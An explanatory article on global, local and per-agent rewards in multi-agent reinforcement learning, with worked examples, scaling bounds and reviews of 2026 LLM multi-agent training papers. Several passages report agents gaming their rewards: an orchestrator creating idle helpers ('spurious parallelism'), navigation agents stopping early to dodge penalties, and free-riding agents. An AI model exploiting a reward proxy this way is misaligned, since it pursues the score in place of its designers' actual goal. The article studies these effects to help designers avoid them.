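# Global and local rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

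## Agents, rewards and the objective of the whole system

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is anything that repeatedly chooses actions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a traffic light, or a language model doing part of a larger job. Often one designer is responsible for all the agents and cares about a single result, such as the number of orders a warehouse ships in a day. Each agent learns from a reward, a number it receives after it acts, so the designer has to turn the desired result into a way of computing each agent's reward.

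One option is to give every agent the same reward, based on the result of the whole system. No agent can then gain at the team's expense, but the larger the team, the harder it is for an agent to identify its own effect on the reward. Another option is to reward each agent for its own results. Agents often learn faster this way, but they can also crowd each other out or withhold help. Much of the research on team rewards is aimed at avoiding this choice, and it uses terms from both reinforcement learning and game theory.

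### From one agent to several

At each time step in single-agent reinforcement learning, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Its return is the sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Learning means changing the policy to maximize the expected return. The formal model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where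 it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 on entering the rightmost cell and nothing anywhere else. This reward is enough to make going right the best policy, without any explicit instruction. With γ = 0.9, the expected return of that policy is 0.976 from the middle cell and 0.857 from the left one.

Littman (1994) pointed out in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this model allows only one agent to adapt and treats any others as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. Littman proposed using the Markov game instead, which game theorists had known since the 1950s as the stochastic game. It consists of a set of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function, a discount factor, and a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i. All agents observe the state s and act at the same time. Their actions form the joint action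 a = (a₁, …, aₙ), and the transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ given s and a. Agent i then receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). Because this reward depends on the joint action, an agent's return depends on every agent's policy, and its best policy is defined only when the other agents' policies are fixed.

The definition does not specify how the n reward functions relate to one another. In a two-player board game, one is the negative of the other. In a market or on a road, they partly agree and partly conflict. In the fully cooperative case, they are all equal. Garrido-Merchán calls this choice "the single most consequential line in an environment specification". This seems right, because the choice determines whether there is an unambiguous best joint policy. When the rewards are equal, there is one (or several that tie), but when they differ, a joint policy that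 is best for one agent may be poor for another.

The standard model of the cooperative case, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), also drops the assumption that every agent sees the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it with private observations for each agent and a single reward function R(s, a) for the whole team. An agent's policy is then a function of its own history of actions and observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a simulator or a central trainer may have access to the full state, but the agents do not have it when they act.

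Equal rewards don't make such problems easy. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8 and then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and it takes a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals could expect a score of 6. If the penalty is 2, the rescuers do best when each follows its own signal, for an expected score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals yields −0.4 on average, so the rescuers do best by ignoring them and always entering the same door together, for an expected score of 0. The two versions differ only in the penalty, since the signals are equally accurate and the rescuers' interests equally aligned in both.

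### Global, local and per-agent rewards

The system objective, G, is the single quantity that the designer wants the whole group of agents to maximise. A global reward, also called a team, shared, common or collective reward, is computed from the result of the whole system, and every agent receives the same one. A local reward, or individual reward, rewards an agent for what it achieved itself. A per-agent reward is any reward that may differ between agents. Every local reward is a per-agent reward, but a per-agent reward can also be computed from the result of the whole system, for instance by estimating how much worse that result would have been without the agent.

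The meaning of "local" varies between papers. *An Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schmidt, Brosig and colleagues, 2022), a survey written with traffic and mobility in mind, uses the term more broadly, including for a reward that an algorithm has extracted from a global one. It describes global rewards as easy to specify and per-agent rewards as harder, because the designer has to get each agent's contribution right.

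Credit assignment means working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a joint result. With a single agent, it means finding which earlier action led to a later reward, and with a team, it also means finding which agent took that action. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of vehicles learning to drive, one of which causes a crash. A global reward falls for all of them, although ideally only the vehicle at fault would be penalized.

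Developers of language-model systems now face the same decision. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Rewards attach to individual tool calls, so each agent could have had its own reward stream, but the researchers trained every agent on the organisation's total reward, without estimating who had contributed what. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score across 16 held-out benchmarks and four limits on team size rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A global reward can therefore carry enough signal for nine agents, at least when they all run on the same weights, as these do. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, had trained only the agent that hands out the work and frozen the rest, partly because credit was ambiguous, according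 to Zarov and colleagues.

The designer wants the whole system to score well on G, so any per-agent reward should be judged by how well the policies it trains score on G. Work on single agents makes a similar distinction. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r\* for the designer's preferences and r̂ for the reward that the agent optimises, which is usually a proxy because designers can rarely specify their preferences exactly. A designer may also replace a correct reward to make learning more efficient, since many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. In the framework of *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a teacher makes this replacement. A local reward in a team tends to be both easier to learn from than G and a proxy for G that may be wrong.

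Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses this term for any method that trains agents with information they will lack later, such as one another's policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history, so a designer can compute rewards from facts that no agent will observe in operation.

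### Equilibrium and social dilemma

A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs fixed.

That test does not involve G, and an equilibrium can be bad for every agent in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although it gives both agents 1 instead of 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all would be better off if all cooperated. In a Markov game, the options are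 whole policies, such as habitually leaving room for others, and a single move may look harmless even when the policy is selfish.

Under a global reward there are no social dilemmas, because one agent's gain is every agent's gain. For the same reason, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy. Suppose two agents share a reward of 0 if both choose the first of two actions, K if both choose the second, and −P if they differ, with K and P positive. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone lowers the reward to −P. Garrido-Merchán uses this game to show that the gap between an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large, even when the agents' interests are identical.

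### Ten robots and two loading bays

In a simple example, ten warehouse robots simultaneously choose between two loading bays, A and B, for a shift. Bay A has better equipment but gets crowded, so each robot there earns a reward of 12 − k, where k is the number of robots in the bay. Bay B has plenty of room, so each robot there earns 2.5 regardless of how many others choose it. This is a Markov game with one state and one step. It is also a congestion game, which means that the reward for using a resource depends on how many agents use it, not on which ones.

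The designer wants the robots' total earnings to be as high as possible, so the system objective is

G(k) = k(12 − k) + 2.5(10 − k).

With a global reward, every robot receives G(k). With a local reward, a robot receives 12 − k if it chose A and 2.5 if it chose B. For example, if four of the ten robots choose A, the global reward is 47 for each robot, while the local reward is 8 for each of the four in A and 2.5 for each of the six in B.

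Expanding the expression gives G(k) = 25 + 9.5k − k², which peaks at k = 4.75. The best whole number is k = 5, where G = 47.5. Any five robots can be the ones that go to A, so 252 of the 1,024 possible joint actions are optimal.

| Robots in A (k) | Total earned in A | Total earned in B | G(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 15 | 47 |
| 5 | 35 | 12.5 | **47.5** |
| 6 | 36 | 10 | 46 |
| 7 | 35 | 7.5 | 42.5 |
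| 8 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 9 | 27 | 2.5 | 29.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

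## Stating the system objective and deciding whether it can be divided

### What to measure, and for how long

A designer usually starts with a goal in words, such as running a warehouse well, and has to turn it into a number. Shi and Knox (2026) describe a procedure for this in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. The designer lists everything the task seems to require and asks why each item matters. For a car, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction sites both matter because they save time, so the objective is a short trip, measured in seconds. Asking why is especially useful with teams, because people tend to write down how they expect the agents to work. For example, "keep every robot busy" is a guess about how to ship many orders, and a crowded warehouse might ship more with two robots parked.

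Some objectives can only be measured indirectly. Shi and Knox suggest using peak acceleration to measure collisions, although a hard but sensible stop would also raise it. If agents could exploit a measure, Shi and Knox advise combining several, so that agents can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

The designer also has to choose the period over which to measure the objective. Robots that skip recharging ship more orders in the next hour but fewer over the whole day. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) mostly discusses scores for whole trips instead of rewards for single steps, on the grounds that the consequences of a whole-trip score are easier to analyse. For language-model organisations, Zarov and colleagues added up all reward earned before a deadline, without discounting, and extended the deadline from two hours to just over five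 during training. Earning the same reward sooner brought no benefit, so working in parallel helped only when it let the agents earn more before the deadline. A deadline like this needs tasks that give credit for partial results, such as the share of software tests passed, because agents would otherwise get no reward for an unfinished job and learn nothing from it.

### Five rules for combining results

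Suppose four agents each attempt a task and succeed independently with probability 0.3. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The designer could define the team reward as the sum of the four results, their average, the best, the worst, or an all-or-nothing score that is 1 only if every agent succeeds. The table gives the expected team reward under each rule. The last column covers four agents that copy one another so closely that they all succeed or all fail.

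| Rule | Four independent agents | Five independent agents | Four agents that copy one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Best result | 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.3 |
| Worst result | 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 | 0.0024 | 0.3 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 | 0.0024 | 0.3 |

The sum makes sense if the agents have four different orders to fill. If all four are fixing the same software bug, it counts four identical fixes as four successes, so the agents have no reason to avoid duplicated work. The sum also rises with every added agent that ever succeeds, however rarely. The average removes this effect of team size, but it can fall when a useful agent joins. A fifth agent with a success probability of 0.1 would lower the average from 0.3 to 0.26, even if that agent sometimes filled an order that no other agent would have filled.

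Under the best-result rule, copying cuts the expected reward from 0.76 to 0.3, so agents do better by trying different approaches. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *s3* for swarms of language-model agents, partly because a sum would give a larger team a higher value simply for being larger.

The worst-result rule directs effort to the weakest agent. If three agents each succeed with probability 0.9 and a fourth with probability 0.1, all four succeed with probability 0.073. Raising the weak agent to 0.2 doubles that to 0.146, while raising a strong one to 1.0 gives only 0.081. Under a sum, the two improvements would be worth the same. The worst-result rule also makes larger teams more likely to fail, because each extra agent can fail.

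When each agent's result is either 0 or 1, the worst result and the all-or-nothing score are the same. They differ when results are graded. For example, if four agents score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.5, the worst result is 0.2 and the all-or-nothing score is 0. If the last agent improves to 0.4, the worst result doubles, but the all-or-nothing score stays at 0, so the agent gets no signal that it is improving.

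When a system has several tasks, the designer must choose how to combine the agents' efforts on each task and how to combine the task scores into a team reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) works out when specialising increases that reward. Suppose four agents each have one unit of effort to divide among four tasks. A task's score is the largest effort any agent puts into it, and the team's reward is the lowest task score. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, the reward is 1. If all agents must divide their effort in the same way, the best they can do is spread it evenly, for a reward of 0.25. If the rules are reversed, so that a task's score is the smallest effort any agent puts into it and the team's reward is the highest task score, all four agents should choose the same task and specialising gains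 nothing.

Amir and colleagues proved a more general version, in which agents divide their effort freely among tasks and a rule combines their efforts on each task into a score. Specialising never helps if the score is higher when agents contribute evenly, or if it depends only on their total effort, as with a plain sum. Specialising can help if the score is higher when effort is concentrated in fewer agents. They trained agents on this allocation game and got the gains that the theory predicts. Specialists also did better under the same pairs of rules in simulated navigation and in a game of tag.

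### Divisible and indivisible objectives

An objective is divisible if the designer can write it as G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ, with each part traceable to one agent. A taxi fleet's profit is an example, because every fare and every litre of fuel belongs to a particular car. Traffic throughput is another, because each traffic light can count the vehicles that cross its junction.

Some objectives can be defined only for the team as a whole. In one task that Jha and colleagues designed, each agent privately receives a number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the full list of numbers in ascending order. In a team of four, a list of only three numbers earns nothing, so success can't be divided into separate contributions from each agent. A designer could give each agent a quarter of the reward, but this would still be a global reward because each share would depend on the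 whole team's result.

Team size also affects the two kinds of objective differently. If each teammate's number reaches a given agent with probability 0.9, that agent gets the full list with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 in a team of four and 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21 in a team of sixteen. In a search where any agent can find the answer alone, as in the best-result row above, N independent agents that each succeed with probability p have a 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ chance of success, which rises with N.

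Being able to trace each agent's part of the total doesn't mean that the part equals the agent's contribution. In the example of ten robots and two loading bays, suppose five robots are in bay A, earning 7 each, and a sixth moves there from bay B. Its own earnings rise from 2.5 to 6, but the extra crowding reduces the other five robots' earnings from 7 to 6 each, so the total falls by 1.5. Every unit of income is still assigned to the robot that earned it, but the robot whose income rose has made the team worse off.

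An agent can also help others without benefiting itself. In the number task, an agent that sends its number to the others gains nothing for its own list, but the others cannot finish without that number. Likewise, an agent in one of Zarov and colleagues' organisations may receive no reward of its own for answering another agent's question.

A designer has to check whether each part of G can be traced to an agent and whether that part depends only on that agent's actions. If both conditions hold, an agent that raises its own part raises G by the same amount, so a local reward is safe. Two taxis in different cities meet both conditions, but two taxis on the same street meet only the first, because a passenger who takes one is lost to the other. Most objectives that look divisible probably fail the second condition too. Difference rewards are meant to measure what an agent contributes to G,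 rather than the part of G traced to it, by comparing G with the value it would have had without the agent.

### Two reward functions from 2026

Published reward functions often mix individual and joint terms. It isn't always obvious who receives the total.

Liu, Li and Amato (2026), in *Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to find objects in simulated buildings, by sight or by sound, without communicating. When there is one object to find, they first compute a reward for each agent at each step:

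rᵢ = −0.02 + (metres by which agent i got closer) + 20 if agent i stops near the object.

All three terms are individual, but Liu and colleagues add the two agents' rewards and train both agents on the sum, so the final reward is global. The objective, however, follows the best-result rule, since an episode succeeds if either agent stops near the object. If one agent is about to arrive, the team still earns a few points when the other walks towards the same object, and if both stop there in the same step, the formula gives 40 points instead of 20. The sum therefore rewards duplicated work, though this probably does little harm in a small room, because success earns 20 points and walking only a few.

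When there are several objects, the team has to find all of them. Its reward at each step is

The reward is −0.02, plus both agents' progress in metres, minus 0.2 for each agent that stops, plus 20 times the share of objects found so far whenever an agent finds a new one.

Only the progress term still consists of separate amounts for each agent. With two objects, the first discovery earns 10 points and the second earns 20. The reward is therefore between a sum, which would give both discoveries equal points, and an all-or-nothing reward, which would give points only for the second.

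In the largest building, where Liu and colleagues had rescaled the reward terms to encourage exploration, a higher reward only partly reflected success. Pairs whose agents could both see and hear earned far more reward than the other pairs, but their success rate was only somewhat higher, at 26% against 19% for pairs that could only see and 20% for pairs that could only hear. Liu and colleagues explain that agents sometimes stopped after reaching the easier objects, because this spared them large penalties from the progress term.

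Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a longer formula for drones that fly through mazes to their goals:

| Term | What it depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The drone's distance to its goal, and any improvement on its closest approach so far | Individual |
| Novelty | How rarely this drone has visited its current position | Individual |
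| Heading and stagnation | Flying towards a visible goal, minus penalties for circling or getting stuck | Individual |
| Safety | Penalties for coming close to obstacles and for collisions | Individual |
| Arrival | A reward in three stages as the drone nears and reaches its goal | Individual |
| Synchronisation | The progress of the drone that is furthest behind, minus a penalty for the distance between drones | Joint |
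| Arrival gap | A penalty for the difference between the drones' arrival times | Joint |
| Team events | Bonuses when all drones are near or at their goals, and a penalty for collisions | Joint |

Su and Aouf describe the total as the reward "assigned to agent i", but their formula adds the joint terms to the individual terms of all the drones, so the total doesn't depend on i. As written, it is a global reward built largely from individual parts. If one drone circles in a dead end, every other drone's reward falls too. If each drone received only its own individual terms plus the joint ones, the same table would describe a per-agent reward. Anyone reusing the formula would need to check which version the code computes.

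Some terms also have side effects. Each drone keeps its own record of visited positions, so two drones can explore the same corridor and both collect the full novelty reward. The synchronisation term uses the worst-result rule, so it favours helping the slowest drone. The arrival-gap penalty is more doubtful, because the team can reduce it either by speeding up the last drone or by delaying the first. The penalty is fine if the drones need to arrive together, but it works against the objective if the designer only wants them to arrive soon.

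### Team size and the price of an agent

A reward formula tuned for two agents may set different priorities for ten. In the drone reward, the individual terms add up over all drones while most of the joint terms keep their size, so the joint terms matter less as the team grows unless the designer raises their coefficients. Liu and colleagues set the time penalty at 0.02 per agent per step with one object, or 0.04 for a pair, but at 0.02 for the whole team with several objects. Both are valid, but a per-agent penalty puts more pressure on a large team to finish quickly than on a small one. A crash between two drones is probably counted three times, once in each drone's safety terms and once in the team's collision penalty.

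Penalties for computation need the same care. Jha and colleagues give a successful team a reward of 1 minus a quarter of the share of its text allowance that it used. A team that succeeds on half its allowance gets 0.875, whatever its size. A team that fails gets 0 however much text it used, so it cannot gain by giving up early. The rule is convenient for training, but it doesn't help a designer choose a team size, because a successful team of sixteen that uses half its allowance gets the same reward as a successful team of four that does, despite using four times as much text.

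Under the best-result rule, adding another attempt always improves the objective unless each agent has a cost. In the example with p = 0.3, the fifth agent adds 0.072 to the chance of success and the tenth adds 0.012. If each agent cost 0.05, on a scale where success is worth 1, the designer should stop at six. Gains can also be small in practice. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel helper agents raised the final score on randomly chosen programming tasks only slightly, at several times the cost of a single agent.

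Some designers nevertheless deliberately reward the use of extra agents, because a model may otherwise never learn to delegate. Zarov and colleagues subtract a penalty for every position that an organisation leaves unfilled. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) gives the agent that assigns work an extra reward for creating helpers. That agent may then create helpers with nothing useful to do, which the Kimi Team calls "spurious parallelism". The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this as one of five recurring failures of reward design in such teams.

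The Kimi Team has three defences. It adds a second reward for subtasks that helpers finish, and it shrinks both extra rewards to zero during training, so that by the end only the task's result counts. It also measures time by the slowest helper in each parallel group. If the main agent takes one step and three helpers take 5, 5 and 20 steps, the group counts as 21 steps. Splitting the same work evenly, at 10 steps each, reduces that to 11, while adding an idle fourth helper doesn't change the count. Shrinking the extra rewards to zero seems the most useful of these ideas for other designers, because it lets them use a crude incentive early in training without keeping it as part of the objective.

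### Objectives in plain language

The position paper *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) argues that hand-built numerical rewards for multi-agent coordination are becoming obsolete. It expects people to describe what they want in ordinary language instead and leave the rest of the work to language models.

Su and colleagues' strongest evidence is Eureka, which uses GPT-4 to write a reward function from a simulator's source code and a task description, then revise it based on the training results. Eureka's rewards beat those of human specialists on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. In another system, CARD, a language model also judges whether the trained behaviour fits the description, so no human is needed for the revisions. Su and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason by being rewarded for answers that can be checked. That example seems a poor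 fit, since the score given to a checked answer is itself a numerical reward.

Most of this evidence comes from single agents, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. They propose five experiments to test the idea on teams but do not run them. One would compare rewards written by experts with rewards written by language models on multi-agent benchmarks. Another would increase the team from 2 to 50 agents and record how much human design time each approach takes. They accept that the shift would look premature if the language models' rewards repeatedly performed worse than the experts'.

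Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 and can probably write the code for a reward, but ordinary language leaves open most of the choices in this section. Su and colleagues note that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of one another's way or actively helping. Another of their sample instructions is to maximise coverage while minimising redundancy. A language model could turn that into a global reward, where every agent receives the same count of all the places the team has seen, or into separate rewards, where each agent receives its own count with a penalty for overlap. Both are reasonable readings of the instruction, and both are numerical rewards.

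## How learning from global and local rewards scales with the number of agents

Agents find it harder to learn from a global reward as the team grows, and a small calculation shows by how much.

### One agent's effect on a noisy total

Suppose n agents each choose between a right action and a wrong one, and the global reward is the number of agents that choose the right one. An agent that switches from the wrong action to the right one raises the reward by 1. The other agents are still exploring and choose at random, so each adds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent's contribution has a variance of 0.25, so together they give the reward a standard deviation of 0.5√(n − 1).

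With 101 agents, that standard deviation is 5, or five times the effect the agent is trying to detect. The agent can average out the noise by trying each action many times and comparing the mean rewards. After m trials of each action, the difference between the two means has a standard error of 5√(2/m). The true difference is 1, which equals two standard errors when m = 200. With n agents, reaching two standard errors takes m = 2(n − 1) trials of each action, so a team ten times as large needs about ten times as many trials. With a local reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, a single trial would be enough.

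All the agents can learn from the same trials, so the whole team needs about 400 trials, not 400 for each agent. At two standard errors, each agent still has a 2.3% chance of settling on the wrong action, so about two of the 101 will. Replacing the sum with an average doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise by the same factor. The noise does fall relative to the effect as the other agents improve. Once each of them is right 90% of the time, the standard deviation falls to 3 and 72 trials of each action suffice. In this example, a global reward is therefore least informative at the start of training.

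Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version for policy-gradient methods, which repeatedly use sampled returns to estimate the direction that will raise a policy's expected return, then adjust the policy in that direction. They compared an estimate based on everyone's actions with one in which the other agents' actions had been averaged out. The first estimate has extra variance, which can grow linearly with the number of agents and with the square of how much a single action matters. In the example, a right action is worth 0.5 more than a random one, so each teammate adds the square of that, 0.25. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, confirmed the linear growth in a small congestion game. They conclude that keeping the error constant requires more experience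 per update as the team grows.

Linear growth is the good case, because every right action adds to the total reward. Under an all-or-nothing rule, 20 agents choosing at random between two actions would all be right about once in a million trials, and every other trial would return 0. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyses a simple cooperative problem in which the probability of a policy-gradient step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The variance of the gradient estimate also falls as agents are added, because the reward is almost always 0. Low variance alone therefore doesn't show that the reward signal is informative.

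A larger team does not always make learning harder. If all 101 agents run the same policy and the same action is right for all of them, changing that policy changes the total reward by 101 instead of 1. Many practical systems share one set of weights among their agents, which probably explains some of the successes of global rewards described below.

### The most that a total can reveal

The agents in this calculation are naive because each treats its teammates as noise. A central learner that chose every agent's action could do better. For example, it could hold all the actions fixed, switch one at a time, and observe whether the total reward rises or falls. This takes n + 1 trials and makes no mistakes.

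Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, found a limit that applies to every algorithm, however much computing power it has. Their problem has a single state and lasts one step. Each agent has two actions, and a coin toss decides in advance which of them pays 1 and which pays 0. The learner sees only the average of these payments. To prove the limit, Bagnell and Ng count the policies that the learner could possibly end up with:

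1. After each trial, the global reward takes one of n + 1 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/n.
2. After m trials, the learner has therefore seen one of at most (n + 1)ᵐ sequences of rewards. If the learner is deterministic, each sequence leads to one final policy, so it can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ policies.
3. Any particular policy is right for about half the agents, since coin tosses decided what was right. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expectation, puts the probability that the policy scores 1 − 2ε or more at no more than exp(−2(0.5 − 2ε)²n).
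4. The probability that any of the learner's possible policies scores that well is at most (n + 1)ᵐ times this number. As long as the product is below 1/4, the learner will usually fail, so there must be at least one set of coin tosses on which it does.

Solving for m, with ε just under 0.05 and natural logarithms, gives

m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1).

A learner needs at least this many trials to guarantee a policy whose score is within ε of the best possible. Bagnell and Ng extend the argument to learners that make random choices.

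The table compares the bound with the two methods above. The first method leaves about 2% of agents wrong, while the second gets them all right.

| Agents | Comparing averages | Switching one agent at a time | Lower bound for any method | Seeing each agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 400 trials | 101 | 7 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 4,000 | 1,001 | 47 | 1 |
| 10,000 | about 40,000 | 10,001 | 348 | 1 |
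| 100,000 | about 400,000 | 100,001 | 2,780 | 1 |

Bagnell and Ng illustrate the result with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, and say that learning may take "on the order of" 100,000 days, or 274 years. Their formula includes a logarithm that this estimate ignores, and gives only about 2,800 days, or almost eight years, which is still far too long for a city.

The reason is that the global reward carries too little information. An average over 100,000 agents can take 100,001 values, so it carries at most 16.6 bits, but the learner has to answer 100,000 yes-or-no questions. No method of dividing credit can overcome this limit if it uses only the global reward.

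But this result is for the worst case. In the problem that Bagnell and Ng construct, the learner can't use the right action for one agent to infer the right action for any other. If one rule worked for every traffic light, the learner would have far fewer than 2^100,000 policies to choose between, and the counting argument would give a much weaker lower bound.

### Why individual rewards need so few trials

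In the one-step problem, a learner that sees each agent's own reward needs one trial. Bagnell and Ng also prove that in problems with many steps, the number of trials grows only with log n, under several assumptions. Each agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of a small neighbourhood of agents. The learner knows which agents are in each neighbourhood, and no neighbourhood has more than B members, however large the system. An agent's local reward depends only on its own state and action. The learner also has an exploration policy that tries every action in every combination of neighbouring states with at least some minimum probability.

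The learner runs the exploration policy and records what happens. It uses these records to estimate how each agent's state changes and the reward each agent receives, which gives a model of the whole system. It then uses this model to search for the policy with the highest global reward.

The logarithm appears because each estimate uses only local data. A single traffic light's behaviour takes no longer to learn in a large city than in a small one. A larger city has more estimates that all have to be accurate, but the probability that a given estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the amount of data. Suppose that the right action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. By Hoeffding's inequality, 22 trials of each action are enough for all of 100 agents to identify the right one with 95% probability, and 41 trials are enough for 100,000 agents.

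This describes only how the amount of experience needed grows, and that amount can still be large. If each junction has ten equally likely states and a neighbourhood contains five junctions, there are 100,000 combinations of states. With two actions, random exploration can be relied on to produce a particular combination and action only about once in 200,000 trials. That is far more than the 2,780 in the table, although the learner would need far fewer trials if it could pool data from similar junctions. Searching the finished model can also take a lot of computation, but Bagnell and Ng consider this preferable to years of real experience.

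The result also assumes that neighbourhoods stay bounded as the team grows. In the example of ten robots and two loading bays, every robot in bay A slows down every other robot there, so the neighbourhood is the whole team, B grows with n, and the result no longer gives any guarantee. Streets, power grids and computer networks fit the assumption better, and later work builds rewards from graphs of which agents affect one another.

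### Local rewards as information and as goals

In Bagnell and Ng's procedure, the learner uses the agents' local rewards as data about how the system works, then chooses a policy based on the global reward. No agent pursues its own local reward, so the log n result is not a case for giving each agent its own reward to maximise. For example, the chosen policy may have a traffic light hold back its own cars because the next junction is about to jam, which a light that learned only to maximise its own throughput would have no reason to do.

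The loading bay example shows the same difference. A planner with records of each robot's rewards would soon learn how each bay rewards robots, and would then send five robots to bay A. If each robot maximised its own reward instead, more than five would go there.

Bagnell and Ng's two demonstrations differ in this respect. In the first, up to 400 independent agents face the noisy choice described above, with reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One learner estimates the individual rewards from the totals by least squares, while the other observes them directly. Both have the same objective, so the second learns faster only because it has more information. A gradient method that used only the total did worse than both.

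In the second demonstration, the goals differ as well. The agents manage computers in a ring and decide which machines to reboot. A machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Bagnell and Ng trained the agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, using either the global reward or only the rewards of each agent's neighbourhood. With the global reward, the number of trials needed rose roughly linearly with the number of agents. With local rewards, it stayed about the same for every size tested, up to more than 100 agents. Bagnell and Ng point out that, despite its speed, the local learner "is not guaranteed to converge to the globally optimal (cooperative) solution". It probably did well here because a failure mostly harms nearby machines, whose rewards the agent shared.

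Yang and Liu recently developed a method intended to give each agent individual information while keeping the global objective. It suits systems for which engineers already have a mathematical model of good operation, such as an even load across servers. At each step, the method calculates whether an agent's action moved the system towards that ideal state or away from it, and adds the result to the usual learning signal. In simulated cloud scheduling and power dispatch, agents converged within ten episodes on average at every team size tested, up to 1,500 agents.

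The reasons for this success resemble Bagnell and Ng's assumptions. Each server receives only a few new jobs per step, so the calculation for one agent involves only a small part of the system. Yang and Liu prove that the variance of their signal need not grow with the team. However, the signal still includes the global return, with a weight of 1 − α, and the variance of that part does grow. To keep the total variance constant, α would have to approach 1 as agents join, so the largest teams would learn almost entirely from the engineers' model. This is fine if moving towards the model's ideal state improves performance, as Yang and Liu assume. Counterfactual baselines, which compare an agent's action with its alternatives, need no such model, but Yang and Liu argue that these baselines still leave noise that grows with the team.

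### Free riding

An agent with a global reward receives the same amount whether it helped or not. Collecting this reward while contributing little is called free riding, and researchers often call agents that do it lazy agents. "Lazy" is a little misleading, because an agent with a purely global reward stays idle when working hardly changes that reward. Unlike a person who leaves the work to others to save effort, the agent has no individual penalty for effort to avoid.

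A capable teammate makes it even harder for an agent to learn from the global reward. Suppose that two agents look for the same software fix, and the team scores 1 if either finds it. The second agent currently never succeeds but could learn to succeed 30% of the time. If the first agent also succeeds 30% of the time, this would raise the team's success rate from 0.3 to 0.51, and detecting the improvement at two standard errors would take about 42 trials of each behaviour. If the first agent succeeds 90% of the time, the team's rate would rise only from 0.9 to 0.93, and detecting that would take about 690 trials of each. An agent that learns slightly faster than its teammate can therefore leave the teammate with almost nothing to learn from. If the slower agent's early attempts also interfere with the faster one, the global reward teaches the slower agent not to act.

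Designers can also create the economic kind of free riding by accident, for example by splitting the team's reward equally but penalizing each agent for its own energy use. If an agent produces 1 unit of reward and receives a penalty of 0.2 for the energy it uses, it keeps only 1/n of that unit in a team of n agents, so it does better by stopping work when the team has more than five agents. The reward is no longer purely global, because the penalty differs between agents.

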